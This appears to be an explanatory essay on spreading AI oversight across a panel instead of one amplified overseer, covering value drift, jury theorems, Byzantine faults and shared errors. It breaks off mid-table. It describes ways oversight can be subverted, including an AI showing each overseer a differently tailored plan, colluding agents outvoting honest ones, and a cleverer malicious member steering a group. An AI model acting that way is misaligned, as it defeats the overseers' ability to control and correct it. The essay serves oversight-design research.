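# Spreading oversight authority across many overseers instead of one trusted amplified individual

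## What is an amplified overseer, and why might one person be too few?

An overseer is a person with authority to approve, block or correct what a powerful AI system does. An amplified overseer is one who has far greater abilities than an ordinary person because of AI assistants, biological enhancement or brain emulation. Some AI safety researchers rely heavily on amplified overseers, because an unaided human may be unable to judge what the most capable systems produce. Their proposals mostly describe "a human" or "the overseer", in the singular. Whether several amplified overseers would be safer than one depends on what is likely to go wrong with a person in that position.

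Suppose that a few years from now, an AI company's most capable system runs much of its research. The system asks to move to a new data centre with fewer limits on what it may execute, and submits a plan of several thousand pages. The official in charge cannot read it, so two hundred AI assistants do. They check the code, argue among themselves about the weak points and send up a page and a half of findings. The official asks questions for an hour, gets good answers and approves the move.

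Nearly everything the official knows about the plan came through the assistants, and nobody else had to agree. Even if the official is honest and able, the company is unlikely to notice if two years of such afternoons have slowly changed what the official is willing to approve. A change in what an overseer wants or approves is called value drift if the overseer would have rejected it beforehand.

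*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI agents already carry out chains of actions too long for humans to approve every step. It recommends that humans make decisions at set points, matched to how risky and how reversible an action is, with AI helping in the review. With fewer decision points, more depends on each decision and on whoever makes it.

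### Three routes to amplification

AI assistance is the only way to amplify an overseer that anyone can try today. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for problems too complicated for a person to judge directly. It splits a problem into easier parts, solves those, and combines the solutions into a training signal for the AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the central step, in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. In what the overview calls imitative amplification, the model learns to imitate the answers that H and M reach together, which gives H a stronger helper for the next round. The overview also lets the model replace H some of the time, for instance whenever the model is confident, so the human share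 of the work can become small.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers introduced the term "amplified oversight" in a 2024 summary of their work because the usual term, "scalable oversight", can also mean checking a large number of outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets the goal of human feedback as good as the human could give after understanding all of the AI's reasons for an output and reflecting on it without limit. The paper's example is an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, but a second AI could search for flaws and point to a few suspicious lines, which a person could judge quickly. In debate, a more elaborate form of the same idea, two copies of an AI attack each other's answers before a human judge. Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier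 than getting away with one, and researchers have not settled whether this is true.

Results so far are modest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. An AI checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. Giving people only the cases on which the checker had low confidence brought the combined accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing them the evidence the checker had found, without its verdict, brought it to 91.3%. When people also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they tended to repeat its mistakes. Once they had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

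Later tests on wider sets of tasks went less well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. They took the most common answer of three raters as the group's verdict. Assistance hardly changed overall accuracy, but it did change which errors people made. On questions that the AI model Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that chose from Sonnet's three best answers. There was a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a method in which Gemini divided up the task and filled in most of the parts.

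Judging the detailed unsafe plans in that study comes closest to an overseer's job. Unaided groups judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, against 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help, while accuracy on safe plans went up with help. Assistance therefore went with more wrongful approvals (letting through an action that should have been stopped) and fewer wrongful blocks (stopping an action that should have gone through), which is the worse trade when an approval cannot be undone. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions and did not isolate the effect of assistance. Their raters were also crowd workers on short tasks, not trained officials with a staff of assistants. Still, accuracy on unsafe plans fell with three people judging each question, all of them using the same AI.

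Laboratories may not be using these methods for real decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier company running scalable oversight protocols in production.

The other two routes are more speculative. Biological enhancement would raise a person's intelligence or stamina with drugs, genetic methods or brain implants. No known method takes an adult far beyond the ordinary range. Brain emulation would scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software, which nobody has done with a human brain. An emulated overseer could work at many times human speed, and operators could copy, pause or restore it. Speed alone would worsen drift. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through ten years in under four days, so its views could change a great deal between weekly meetings.

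### Why a good choice of person may not be enough

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, gave reasons to doubt that choosing the overseer carefully would be enough to prevent drift. His reasons appear in two short posts from December 2018, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", both listed in *Human-AI Safety*, a LessWrong index of writings on the subject.

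A machine learning system that performs well on inputs like those in its training data can fail on unfamiliar ones (researchers call this change in inputs "distributional shift"), and also on "adversarial examples", which are inputs built to fool it. Dai saw no reason why human values should lack the same weakness. People acquired their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random. Sensible human judgement may therefore occupy a small region of possible situations, with a lot of bad judgement all around it. This is a much stronger claim than one many people would grant, that humans have odd blind spots in rare cases.

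A powerful AI could push people out of that region without meaning harm. It could give them power faster than their moral development can keep up, or put them in situations to which their values no longer apply. It could invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what a person likes best is searching for whatever that person rates highest, and the search may turn up errors in the person's judgement as readily as real improvements. If someone asked it for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

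Dai's other problem is deliberate manipulation. When many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to shift other people's values. Attack looks easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target's values have shifted, and an AI can learn from the result. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also remove most of what helps a person's values mature. People with simple, fixed values have an advantage over those who still hope to learn, because they can tell their AI to block every message that might change their minds.

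In the discussion under the posts, one reader argued that gut feeling is the safety check and reflection is the danger, because a grand theory may justify killing a whole class of people, which people would instinctively refuse to do. Dai replied with a case outside the experience that shaped our instincts. Suppose a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May you shut it down? Leaving it running could also be badly wrong, so it isn't a safe default. For the same reason, an overseer can't assume that refusing is the cautious option.

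Rohin Shah, who later worked on amplified oversight at Google DeepMind, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange, and human reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other but pointed out that both can err in the same direction. He cited Nazism and cults as cases in which ordinary humans had misled both without help from AI. Dai's argument relies on analogy and history, and he did not measure how often such failures would occur. Still, it is plausible that an overseer's good record in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar ones, where an amplified overseer would work most of the time.

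Another reader questioned the idea of corrupted values, asking how a person's values can be mistaken if they are the standard. Defining value drift by the overseer's earlier judgement avoids only part of this puzzle. Shah mentioned the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding, agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Most people would call that learning, but a colleague who saw only the reversal could not have told it from drift. Anyone who checks on overseers will meet the same problem.

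Shah hoped to train supervisors out of such faults. Each AI system would have one or more highly trained supervisors and would learn from them to ask whether people were ready for a new technology before handing it over. Dai asked whether these supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running AI without the same training. Shah said they probably would, though he had not thought about it much. Dai then objected that putting people in such powerful positions carries a high risk of corrupting them, and that it would be hard to find training that reliably prevents this. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but was not sure it was fatal to the plan. This unresolved risk is the main reason to look at arrangements that do not depend on any one supervisor remaining trustworthy.

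Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 amplification paper, distinguished two human roles in his scheme, and the distinction limits what a panel of overseers can do. Trainers teach the AI to reason in a helpful and correctable way, and users are the people the finished AI serves. Christiano usually pictured the trainer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. A scheme can select trainers, give them special training, and use them in ways that tolerate their remaining faults. Users are the people whose wishes count, so a trained supervisor cannot replace them. A panel can therefore take over the work of training an AI or approving its actions, but it can help the millions of users whose values an AI might be changing only through the rules it sets for the AI.

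### Does holding power change people?

Dai's warning about powerful positions predates AI, and psychologists have tested versions of it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), business students acting as leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves at a greater cost to the group. An estimated 39% did so when they had one follower and three options, compared with 78% when they had three followers and four options.

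A longer experiment by the same team comes closer to value drift because it recorded people's standards in advance. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish choice. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each. Some leaders received two more followers partway through and later an extra, very lucrative selfish option. Among those who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of the low-power leaders never acted selfishly after the extra power was introduced, compared with 19% of the high-power leaders. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

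It is unclear how much of this is drift. When the extra followers arrived, the selfish choice paid the leader the same as before, and selfishness rose only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. It clearly jumped when leaders got the new option, which offered three times the selfish gain. Temptation may explain much of the result, and a person can break a rule while still believing in it. Either way, an organisation that relies on an overseer's judgement has a problem, but the remedies differ. Reducing temptation helps against weakness of will but does little about an overseer who has sincerely changed their mind.

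Other work suggests that the effect depends on the person. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and colleagues (2012) measured "moral identity", or how important being fair, caring and so on is to a person's sense of self. In the laboratory part, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, students could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved their odds in a lottery, but the organisers would cancel the lottery if the group took too much. Students who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about a time when they felt powerful, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

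There is reason to be cautious about the method. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports preregistered studies that used common techniques for making people feel powerful, and in the first two studies the techniques did not reliably do so. Writing an essay about power is also very different from holding power for years.

The two findings have different implications for whether to use one overseer or several. If power brings out traits a person already had, careful selection helps, and a few badly chosen members need not corrupt the rest of a panel. If power changes most people in the same way, adding overseers helps less. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, just over half of the high-power leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand went on to make the selfish choice at least half of the time, so a panel of five such people could often have had a selfish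 majority. Sharing authority does give each member less power than a sole overseer would have, so a panel might make each member less likely to become selfish, as well as diluting the influence of those who do, though neither experiment tested this.

### Four failures and four kinds of design

Four kinds of failure matter for a group of overseers. One is independent drift, in which an overseer's values change for reasons that do not affect the others, such as a private ambition or a long run of unusual cases. Sharing authority helps most against this failure, because the other overseers can outvote or block the one who has changed.

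A common-cause failure happens when one event or influence makes several overseers fail together. For example, they could all consult the same flawed assistant, or one bad argument could persuade every copy of an emulated mind. Dai warned that real people might all become corrupt in the same direction. They would then keep agreeing with one another, and nobody would see a reason for alarm.

Collusion means overseers secretly act together against the purpose of their role, perhaps to keep their positions or to trade approvals. Capture means an outside party gains control of their decisions by paying, pressuring or persuading them, or by choosing the members. The manipulation by rival AI systems that Dai feared would be capture by persuasion, and also a common-cause failure if it reached every member at once.

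A single overseer decides faster and cannot pass the blame to colleagues, so sharing authority has to add enough safety to make up for losing these advantages. The designs fall into four families. Under a majority vote, an action goes ahead when more than half of the overseers approve it. Supermajority rules require wider agreement, and a veto lets any one overseer block an action. Rotation replaces overseers on a schedule, even if nothing seems wrong with them, and a reset returns an emulated overseer to an earlier saved state. In an independent audit, someone the overseers neither choose nor pay examines how they have been making decisions.

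## How much does a majority vote protect against one overseer's drift?

Suppose the company in the earlier example replaces its one official with a panel of five, gives each member a separate staff of AI assistants, and requires at least three members to approve any action. One or two members whose values have drifted can't approve an action by themselves, so the panel fails only when three or more have drifted. How likely that is depends on how common drift is and whether the members drift independently.

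### Counting drifted members

The simplest model gives every overseer the same probability p of having drifted, and assumes that one member's drift makes another's no more likely. Drifted overseers always vote wrongly and sound ones always vote rightly. A panel with an odd number of members, n, then fails when more than half of them have drifted:

P(panel fails) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to j = n

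C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The rest of each term is the probability that those j members have drifted and the others have not.

If p = 10%, a single overseer fails 10% of the time. A panel of three fails if exactly two members have drifted (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three have (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. For a panel of five, the chance of exactly three drifted members is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%. Four or five drifted members add less than 0.05%, bringing the total to about 0.86%. Five overseers therefore fail about a twelfth as often as one.

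| Chance that each overseer has drifted | One overseer fails | Panel of three fails | Panel of five fails | Panel of seven fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

Voting helps most where drift is already rare. If each overseer has a 30% chance of drifting, a majority vote of seven still fails one time in eight. A panel is a poor substitute for choosing good people, but it makes choosing them more worthwhile. Cutting each overseer's chance of drifting from 10% to 5% halves the failure rate of a single overseer, but it cuts the failure rate of a panel of five by a factor of about seven.

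The model assumes that a drifted overseer always votes wrongly, which overstates the failure rate because a real one would probably still vote correctly on most questions. But it also understates the rate by assuming that sound overseers never make mistakes. If sound members vote wrongly 5% of the time, each member's overall chance of a wrong vote rises from 10% to 14.5%, and the panel of five fails on 2.4% of questions instead of 0.86%.

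The value of p also grows with time in office. If each overseer has a 2% chance of drifting in any year and never drifts back, each has an 18% chance of having drifted after ten years, and a panel of five has a 4.6% chance of failing. After about 35 years, p passes one half. An emulated overseer running at a thousand times human speed would reach that point in about 13 days.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

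The bottom rows of the table follow from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct whatever the group decides. Members vote independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group becomes very large.

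To see why, add two members to a panel. They can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a margin of one. Where the wrong side leads by one, two right votes rescue the decision, and where the right side leads by one, two wrong votes spoil it. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, work out the difference between these two chances. With p as the probability of a wrong vote and n = 2m + 1 members, the two newcomers raise the panel's chance of being right by

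C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ · (1 − 2p)

At p = 10%, going from one overseer to three gains 7.2 percentage points, and going from three to five gains another 1.9, which matches the table. Only the last factor in the expression can be negative, and it is negative when p exceeds one half. In that case each added pair of overseers makes the panel worse, so a single overseer is best.

Power might make p that high if it changes most people in the same way, which the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues gave some reason to fear. The handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, repeats the argument against persistent incompetence that people who learn they are usually wrong can reverse all their judgements and become usually right. This is little comfort with drift, because drifted overseers think their new values are correct and so have no reason to reverse their judgements.

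The theorem requires a correct answer, which can be hard to define for an overseer's decisions because they involve values as well as facts. The Stanford entry points out that the theorem doesn't need moral truths that hold for everyone. A standard that people have constructed is enough if it exists before the vote and does not depend on it. The definition of value drift uses an overseer's own earlier judgement, which could serve as the standard if someone had written it down in enough detail. Without such a standard, a panel whose members have drifted together can call whatever it decides correct.

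The assumption that overseers err independently is much harder to defend, because they share evidence, training and often AI models. Shared mistakes can remove most of the benefit of extra votes.

### Unequal members

Real panels would also violate the assumption that all members are equally reliable. Suppose one overseer votes wrongly 5% of the time and a company adds two colleagues who each vote wrongly 30% of the time. The majority is then wrong 11.1% of the time, more than twice as often as the best member alone. When the best member disagrees with both colleagues, the best member is right about 78% of the time but is always outvoted.

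Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the standard remedy of weighting votes by competence. In this example, the best member's vote should outweigh the other two together, and someone who is usually wrong should get a negative weight. But the weights have to come from past performance. An overseer who was excellent for five years and then drifted would keep a heavy vote until the record showed the drift, so weighting gives that overseer much of the power the panel was meant to take away. Equal votes are somewhat less accurate in ordinary times but protect better against this case.

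Uneven accuracy among overseers can help, though. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, use an older result by Wassily Hoeffding to compare juries with the same average accuracy. If three members are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two members are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, the average is still 70%, but the majority is never wrong. Majority voting works best when errors are concentrated in a minority of members and the others are very reliable. A private ambition that ruins one overseer's judgement fits this pattern. If holding office slightly corrupts every overseer, the same amount of error is spread evenly, and the vote removes less of it.

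### Reliability amplification

Overseers may also have to choose among many possible actions, which a yes-or-no theorem does not cover. Paul Christiano worked on this problem for AI agents in 2016, after noticing that amplification can make a system less reliable as it makes it more capable. If ten agents work on parts of a problem and each has a 1% chance of being bad, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is bad. When any bad agent can spoil the result, that is also the chance of a bad result, and it rises to 63% if ten such groups are combined in the same way. An overseer who relies on a large staff of assistants faces the same difficulty.

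His remedy, which he called reliability amplification, draws three agents at random from the same source. They talk, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Let e be the chance that any one agent is bad. The chance that at least two of the three are bad is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or roughly 3e² for small e, and Christiano treats these cases as lost. The chance that exactly one is bad is much larger, about 3e, so the scheme depends on what happens then. Ideally, the two sound agents approve each other's proposals and reject the third. Both sound proposals then get at least two votes, and the bad one loses because it gets only its author's. This leaves only the failures with two or more bad agents, so the failure rate falls from e to roughly 3e². If e is 1%, that is about 0.03%.

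If the sound agents can't tell good proposals from bad, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and the failure rate stays at a third of 3e, or e. If they do any better than chance, the failure rate falls. For example, if they let a lone bad proposal through one time in ten, a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.32%. Christiano thought a partial gain like this was more likely than the full drop to e². He hoped to repeat the procedure so that several modest gains would add up to a large one.

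#### Sound members have to recognise one another's good proposals

Engineers have long run a calculation three times and taken the majority answer. This works because a calculation has one right answer, so correct runs agree. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that an AI system used this kind of voting to solve a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system generated at least three answers for every move and chose among them by vote, generating more when the vote was close. Some moves needed more than five rounds of voting, but the wrong answers varied enough that none of them won.

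Many decisions have more than one good answer. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and 1 bad one, and each agent picks among the hundred at random. Three agents will usually pick three different answers. If the sound agents can't recognise that another agent's answer is also good, the vote can't separate the good answers from the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1% however many agents take part. Besides good values, sound agents therefore need enough common understanding to settle on one good plan. If the plan spans many decisions, they must also be able to continue it if the agent who proposed it turns out to be bad.

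A panel that only approves or blocks plans avoids part of this trouble, since its sound members can all give the same answer to the same question. The trouble returns when the panel writes the plans, or when several plans are acceptable and members vote only for their favourites. Approval voting helps because two sound members can support each other's plans as well as their own.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a safety bound for an algorithm based on a closely related idea. The algorithm combines several AI models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round it draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model would have produced it. It averages the s lowest probabilities, divides by the average of all of them, and accepts the output with the resulting probability. If it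 has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

With three models and s = 2, an output that only the bad model would produce has two zeros among its probabilities, so the algorithm never accepts it. It also never accepts a brilliant output that only one safe model would produce. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because a model that produces a brilliant output no other model would produce might be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that looked elegant when the US standards agency adopted it but turned out to contain a backdoor. The algorithm would not help in Christiano's example, where every agent is equally likely to give each of the hundred answers, because it would accept the first answer drawn, which is bad 1% of the time. Human overseers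 could apply the same principle, but without the guarantee, because people can't report the probability that they would have written a given plan. Even harmless language models may have output probabilities that overlap so little that the algorithm often gives no answer.

#### A bad member must not be much cleverer than the rest

Christiano's other condition is that the agents have roughly balanced abilities. He imagined two friendly humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence. The humans outnumber it, but it will probably have far more influence on what they decide. Even if they would never accept its own proposal, it can vote for one of theirs, and it will do so if it sees a flaw in that proposal that neither human can see.

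In the worst case, one bad member can steer the whole group, so a larger panel is more likely to fail. If each overseer has an independent 10% chance of drifting, a panel of three fails 27% of the time and a panel of five 41%. This is a serious problem for amplified overseers because amplification may be very uneven. One emulation might run faster than the others, or one official might get a better model a year before the rest. To get the protection of a majority vote, a company would have to give its overseers similar assistance, even if this means holding back the most capable.

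*MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for groups of AI agents that debate before answering, tested what happens when three of five agents collude on the same wrong answer. The attack changed the group's final answer in 28.3% of cases, but only 3.26% of the honest agents who had started with the right answer abandoned it. The attackers won mostly by outvoting the honest agents, not by persuading them. *MADBench* notes that better-prepared proposals with supporting evidence might persuade more agents. The test also did not pit ordinary agents against a much cleverer one, which is the case that worried Christiano.

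#### Deliberation uses time

Agents who have to criticise one another's proposals have less time to think about their own, as Christiano also noticed. Arrhenius and Markström studied a version of this trade-off in which a committee has a fixed budget of working time, so three voters each get a third of the time a lone voter would have. Each voter starts at 50% accuracy and improves steadily. If a lone voter reaches 80% accuracy with the full budget, each of the three reaches only 60%, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time. In this model, the three have to learn more than twice as fast as the lone voter to gain any advantage, and three times as fast to keep it at every budget. They might manage this by dividing up the investigation or teaching one another.

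An amplified overseer's AI assistants may be easy to copy, so the scarce resource is probably the overseer's own attention. Five overseers who each spend an hour on the data-centre plan are a different safeguard from five who each spend twelve minutes on it.

### Members who tell different people different things

So far, the analysis has assumed that every member casts one vote and everyone sees the same result. Agreement is harder to reach if a dishonest member can tell one colleague that the vote was "approve" and another that it was "block". *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors, and the loyal ones must still agree on a plan. Computer scientists now use "Byzantine" for a component that may do anything, including lying selectively.

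Three members cannot coordinate reliably if one is a traitor. Suppose Ana chairs a panel and must pass a decision to Ben and Carl. Honest colleagues must follow her decision if she is honest, and must act the same way as each other even if she isn't. Ben hears "approve" from Ana, but Carl tells him that Ana said "block". Ben can't tell whether Carl is lying or Ana told them different things. Since Ana may be honest, he has to approve. But if Ana is the traitor and did tell Carl "block", Carl has to block by the same reasoning. Ben and Carl then act on opposite decisions, although both are honest.

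Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger groups. If 3f members could survive f traitors, three people could each act for f of the members and solve the three-person case, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members, so that more than two thirds are honest. Four members can survive one traitor. Ana sends her decision to three colleagues, each colleague tells the others what Ana said, and each takes the majority of the three versions. If one colleague lies, the two honest ones still have two correct versions each. If Ana lies, all three colleagues see the same three versions and so reach the same conclusion. Larger groups repeat the relaying, and surviving f traitors takes f + 1 rounds of messages.

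Fewer overseers are needed if every member's vote goes on a public tally that nobody can alter. A traitor can still vote wrongly but can't report different votes to different members. The honest members then need only outnumber the traitors, so 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f traitors, provided that the honest ones vote alike. With such a tally, five overseers can tolerate two traitors. Without it, five are guaranteed to tolerate only one, and tolerating two would take seven.

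In the running example, where p is 10%, a panel of five has a 0.86% chance of including three or more bad members, but an 8.1% chance of including two or more. If drifted members also deceived their colleagues selectively, losing the honest tally would remove almost all of the guaranteed benefit of having five overseers instead of one. Most drifted overseers would probably vote openly for what they now believe, so the larger requirement matters mainly for deliberate traitors. Even so, keeping a public record of votes is easy compared with finding two more trustworthy people.

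If members sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, a chair who sends contradictory orders leaves proof of it. Lamport and colleagues show that honest members can then agree on what the chair said, however many traitors there are. But a group that decides by majority still needs more honest members than traitors.

The same reasoning applies to the information that goes into a vote. Lamport and colleagues warn that majority voting among computers is reliable only if all the working computers receive the same input, and a faulty sensor can send them different readings. Similarly, an AI system that submits a plan for approval could show each overseer a version that suits that overseer's worries, and the panel would count five honest votes on five different plans. Signing and publishing a single version prevents this, but if that version is misleading, all the overseers are misled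 at once.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends similar methods for groups of AI models, so that sound models can override a faulty one. Experiments with small open models suggest that the models will not follow such methods unless someone builds them in. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any number. Even without traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. With the larger of the two models, warning agents of possible traitors cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Real traitors, who had to send everyone the same message, rarely led the group to agree on a wrong value. They mostly stopped it from finishing, which on an oversight panel would mean delay or a wrongful block.

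In a similar game, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that agents often failed to agree even when there were few enough traitors that, under the 3f + 1 rule, a method for reaching agreement exists. They then had software remove the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, with as many removed from each end as there were traitors. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. Removing more than necessary did no harm, which is useful because a real panel would not know how many traitors it had. The traitors had orders to push towards the extremes, where the filter catches them, and Anand and Pappas note that a subtler traitor could keep its proposals within the range of the honest ones.

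## What happens when the overseers share the same mistakes?

Paul Christiano imagined a panel of copies of himself. One day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed. The other copies would not feel it that day, so they could outvote that copy. A clever argument for sabotaging the group is more dangerous, because if it convinces one copy, it will convince every copy that reads it, and a panel of ten will then be no safer than a single copy.

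Christiano used the word "attack" for a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. An attack that works on every member is a common-cause failure, and voting does not protect against it. This can happen with five different people as well as with copies of one person.

When overseers are copies of one another, even errors that should be random may coincide. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes tests in which four separate calls to the same AI model each had to choose at random, picking one option a third of the time, without communicating. Independent choices at that rate would be unanimous 21% of the time, but four calls to a model named Luna were unanimous 33% of the time when they all received the same random identifier.

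### Security amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed security amplification, which defends against attacks by splitting a question into pieces so that no member sees a dangerous input whole. Suppose the plan to move to a new data centre comes with a forty-page argument that the old limits are no longer necessary. One member checks whether one statement follows from two others, another checks a single figure, and others combine the answers from short reports. Nobody reads the whole argument, which protects the members if only the complete version can mislead them.

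For this to work, the pieces have to be simpler than the whole. Christiano measured the complexity of a question Q by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it when inventing questions at random:

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Here μ(Q) is the probability that a person comes up with the question Q. Half of the time, the person invents a larger question and picks one of the smaller questions that arise in answering it. "When did this happen?" is therefore simple, because it arises from a huge number of larger questions, such as those about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. If each question splits into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as someone who sees only that part has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole.

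Some questions are too basic to split any further. If all of these are simpler than the simplest attack on one person, the group can keep splitting a dangerous question until every piece is safe. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on any member. An attack on a group made up of such groups would have to be more complex still.

People could test whether the basic questions are safe. Someone who invents a question every 30 seconds during working hours could write about 200,000 a year. Christiano thought ten people, with some effort to target likely weaknesses, could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe relying on a careful overseer to withstand 100 million questions and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, but he did not know where in between attacks would start to appear.

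Splitting up the work also makes a group less capable. A group can translate a French sentence without any member seeing all of it, but the translation will be worse. An oversight panel would have the same problem, because a plan can be dangerous even if every step looks harmless.

The hardest case is an argument that stays convincing even after members check each step separately and check the procedure they used. Christiano had trouble imagining a plainly wrong argument like this and wasn't sure it would count as unreasonably convincing. Wei Dai feared arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong, which suggests that an overseer should take the possibility seriously. Christiano later said that his specific method of splitting questions could not work by itself, although he still found the general approach plausible.

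One critic described the approach as building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents and doubted that the whole would behave well. Christiano had already accepted that it might not. Suppose one member asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which action would best serve those values. Both questions are innocent, but a group that acts on the second answer is pursuing its own estimate of the user's values, though no member chose this. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* is more sceptical and finds no concrete set-up in which all the parts of his wider scheme work at once. Until someone solves these problems, a panel that votes on whole plans needs other ways to keep its members from failing together.

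### How much a small shared risk costs

The panel of five in the earlier example fails 0.86% of the time if each member has an independent 10% chance of drifting. Now suppose that each member still drifts 10% of the time, but in 2% of cases a single influence makes all five drift together. In the other 98% of cases, members drift independently with a probability of 8.2%, which keeps each member's total at 10%. Three or more of them then drift in 0.48% of those cases, so the panel's failure rate is

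0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0048 ≈ 2.5%

The failure rate has almost tripled, although no member is less reliable than before. Going from five members to seven lowers it to 2.1%, but adding more members can't bring it below 2%.

Making individual members more reliable now helps much less. If the company halves the chance of independent drift, the failure rate of the panel of five falls from 2.5% to 2.1%. If it halves the chance of the shared event instead, the rate falls to 1.5%.

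### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much information a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. With k members, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where r is the average correlation between the errors of two members. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If every member is wrong with probability p, then

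r = (probability that both are wrong − p²) / (p (1 − p))

A value of 0 means that members err independently, and 1 means that they always err together. Correlated errors don't cancel out when averaged, so the average of k correlated votes varies as much from question to question as the average of a smaller number of independent votes. The formula gives that smaller number.

In the example, two given members are both wrong 2.65% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. This makes r about 0.18, so five votes are equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, about 5.4 here, so even a panel of a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than six independent votes.

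The effective number does not determine how often the majority is right. Reviewing work on jury theorems in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) note that panels with the same individual accuracy and correlation can have very different failure rates. Suppose instead that 38% of questions are hard and no event makes everyone drift. On the hard questions, each member independently votes wrongly 26.5% of the time, and nobody errs on the rest. Each member is still wrong about 10% of the time, and r is still about 0.18.

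| Members | Independent errors | All fail together in 2% of cases | Errors only on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
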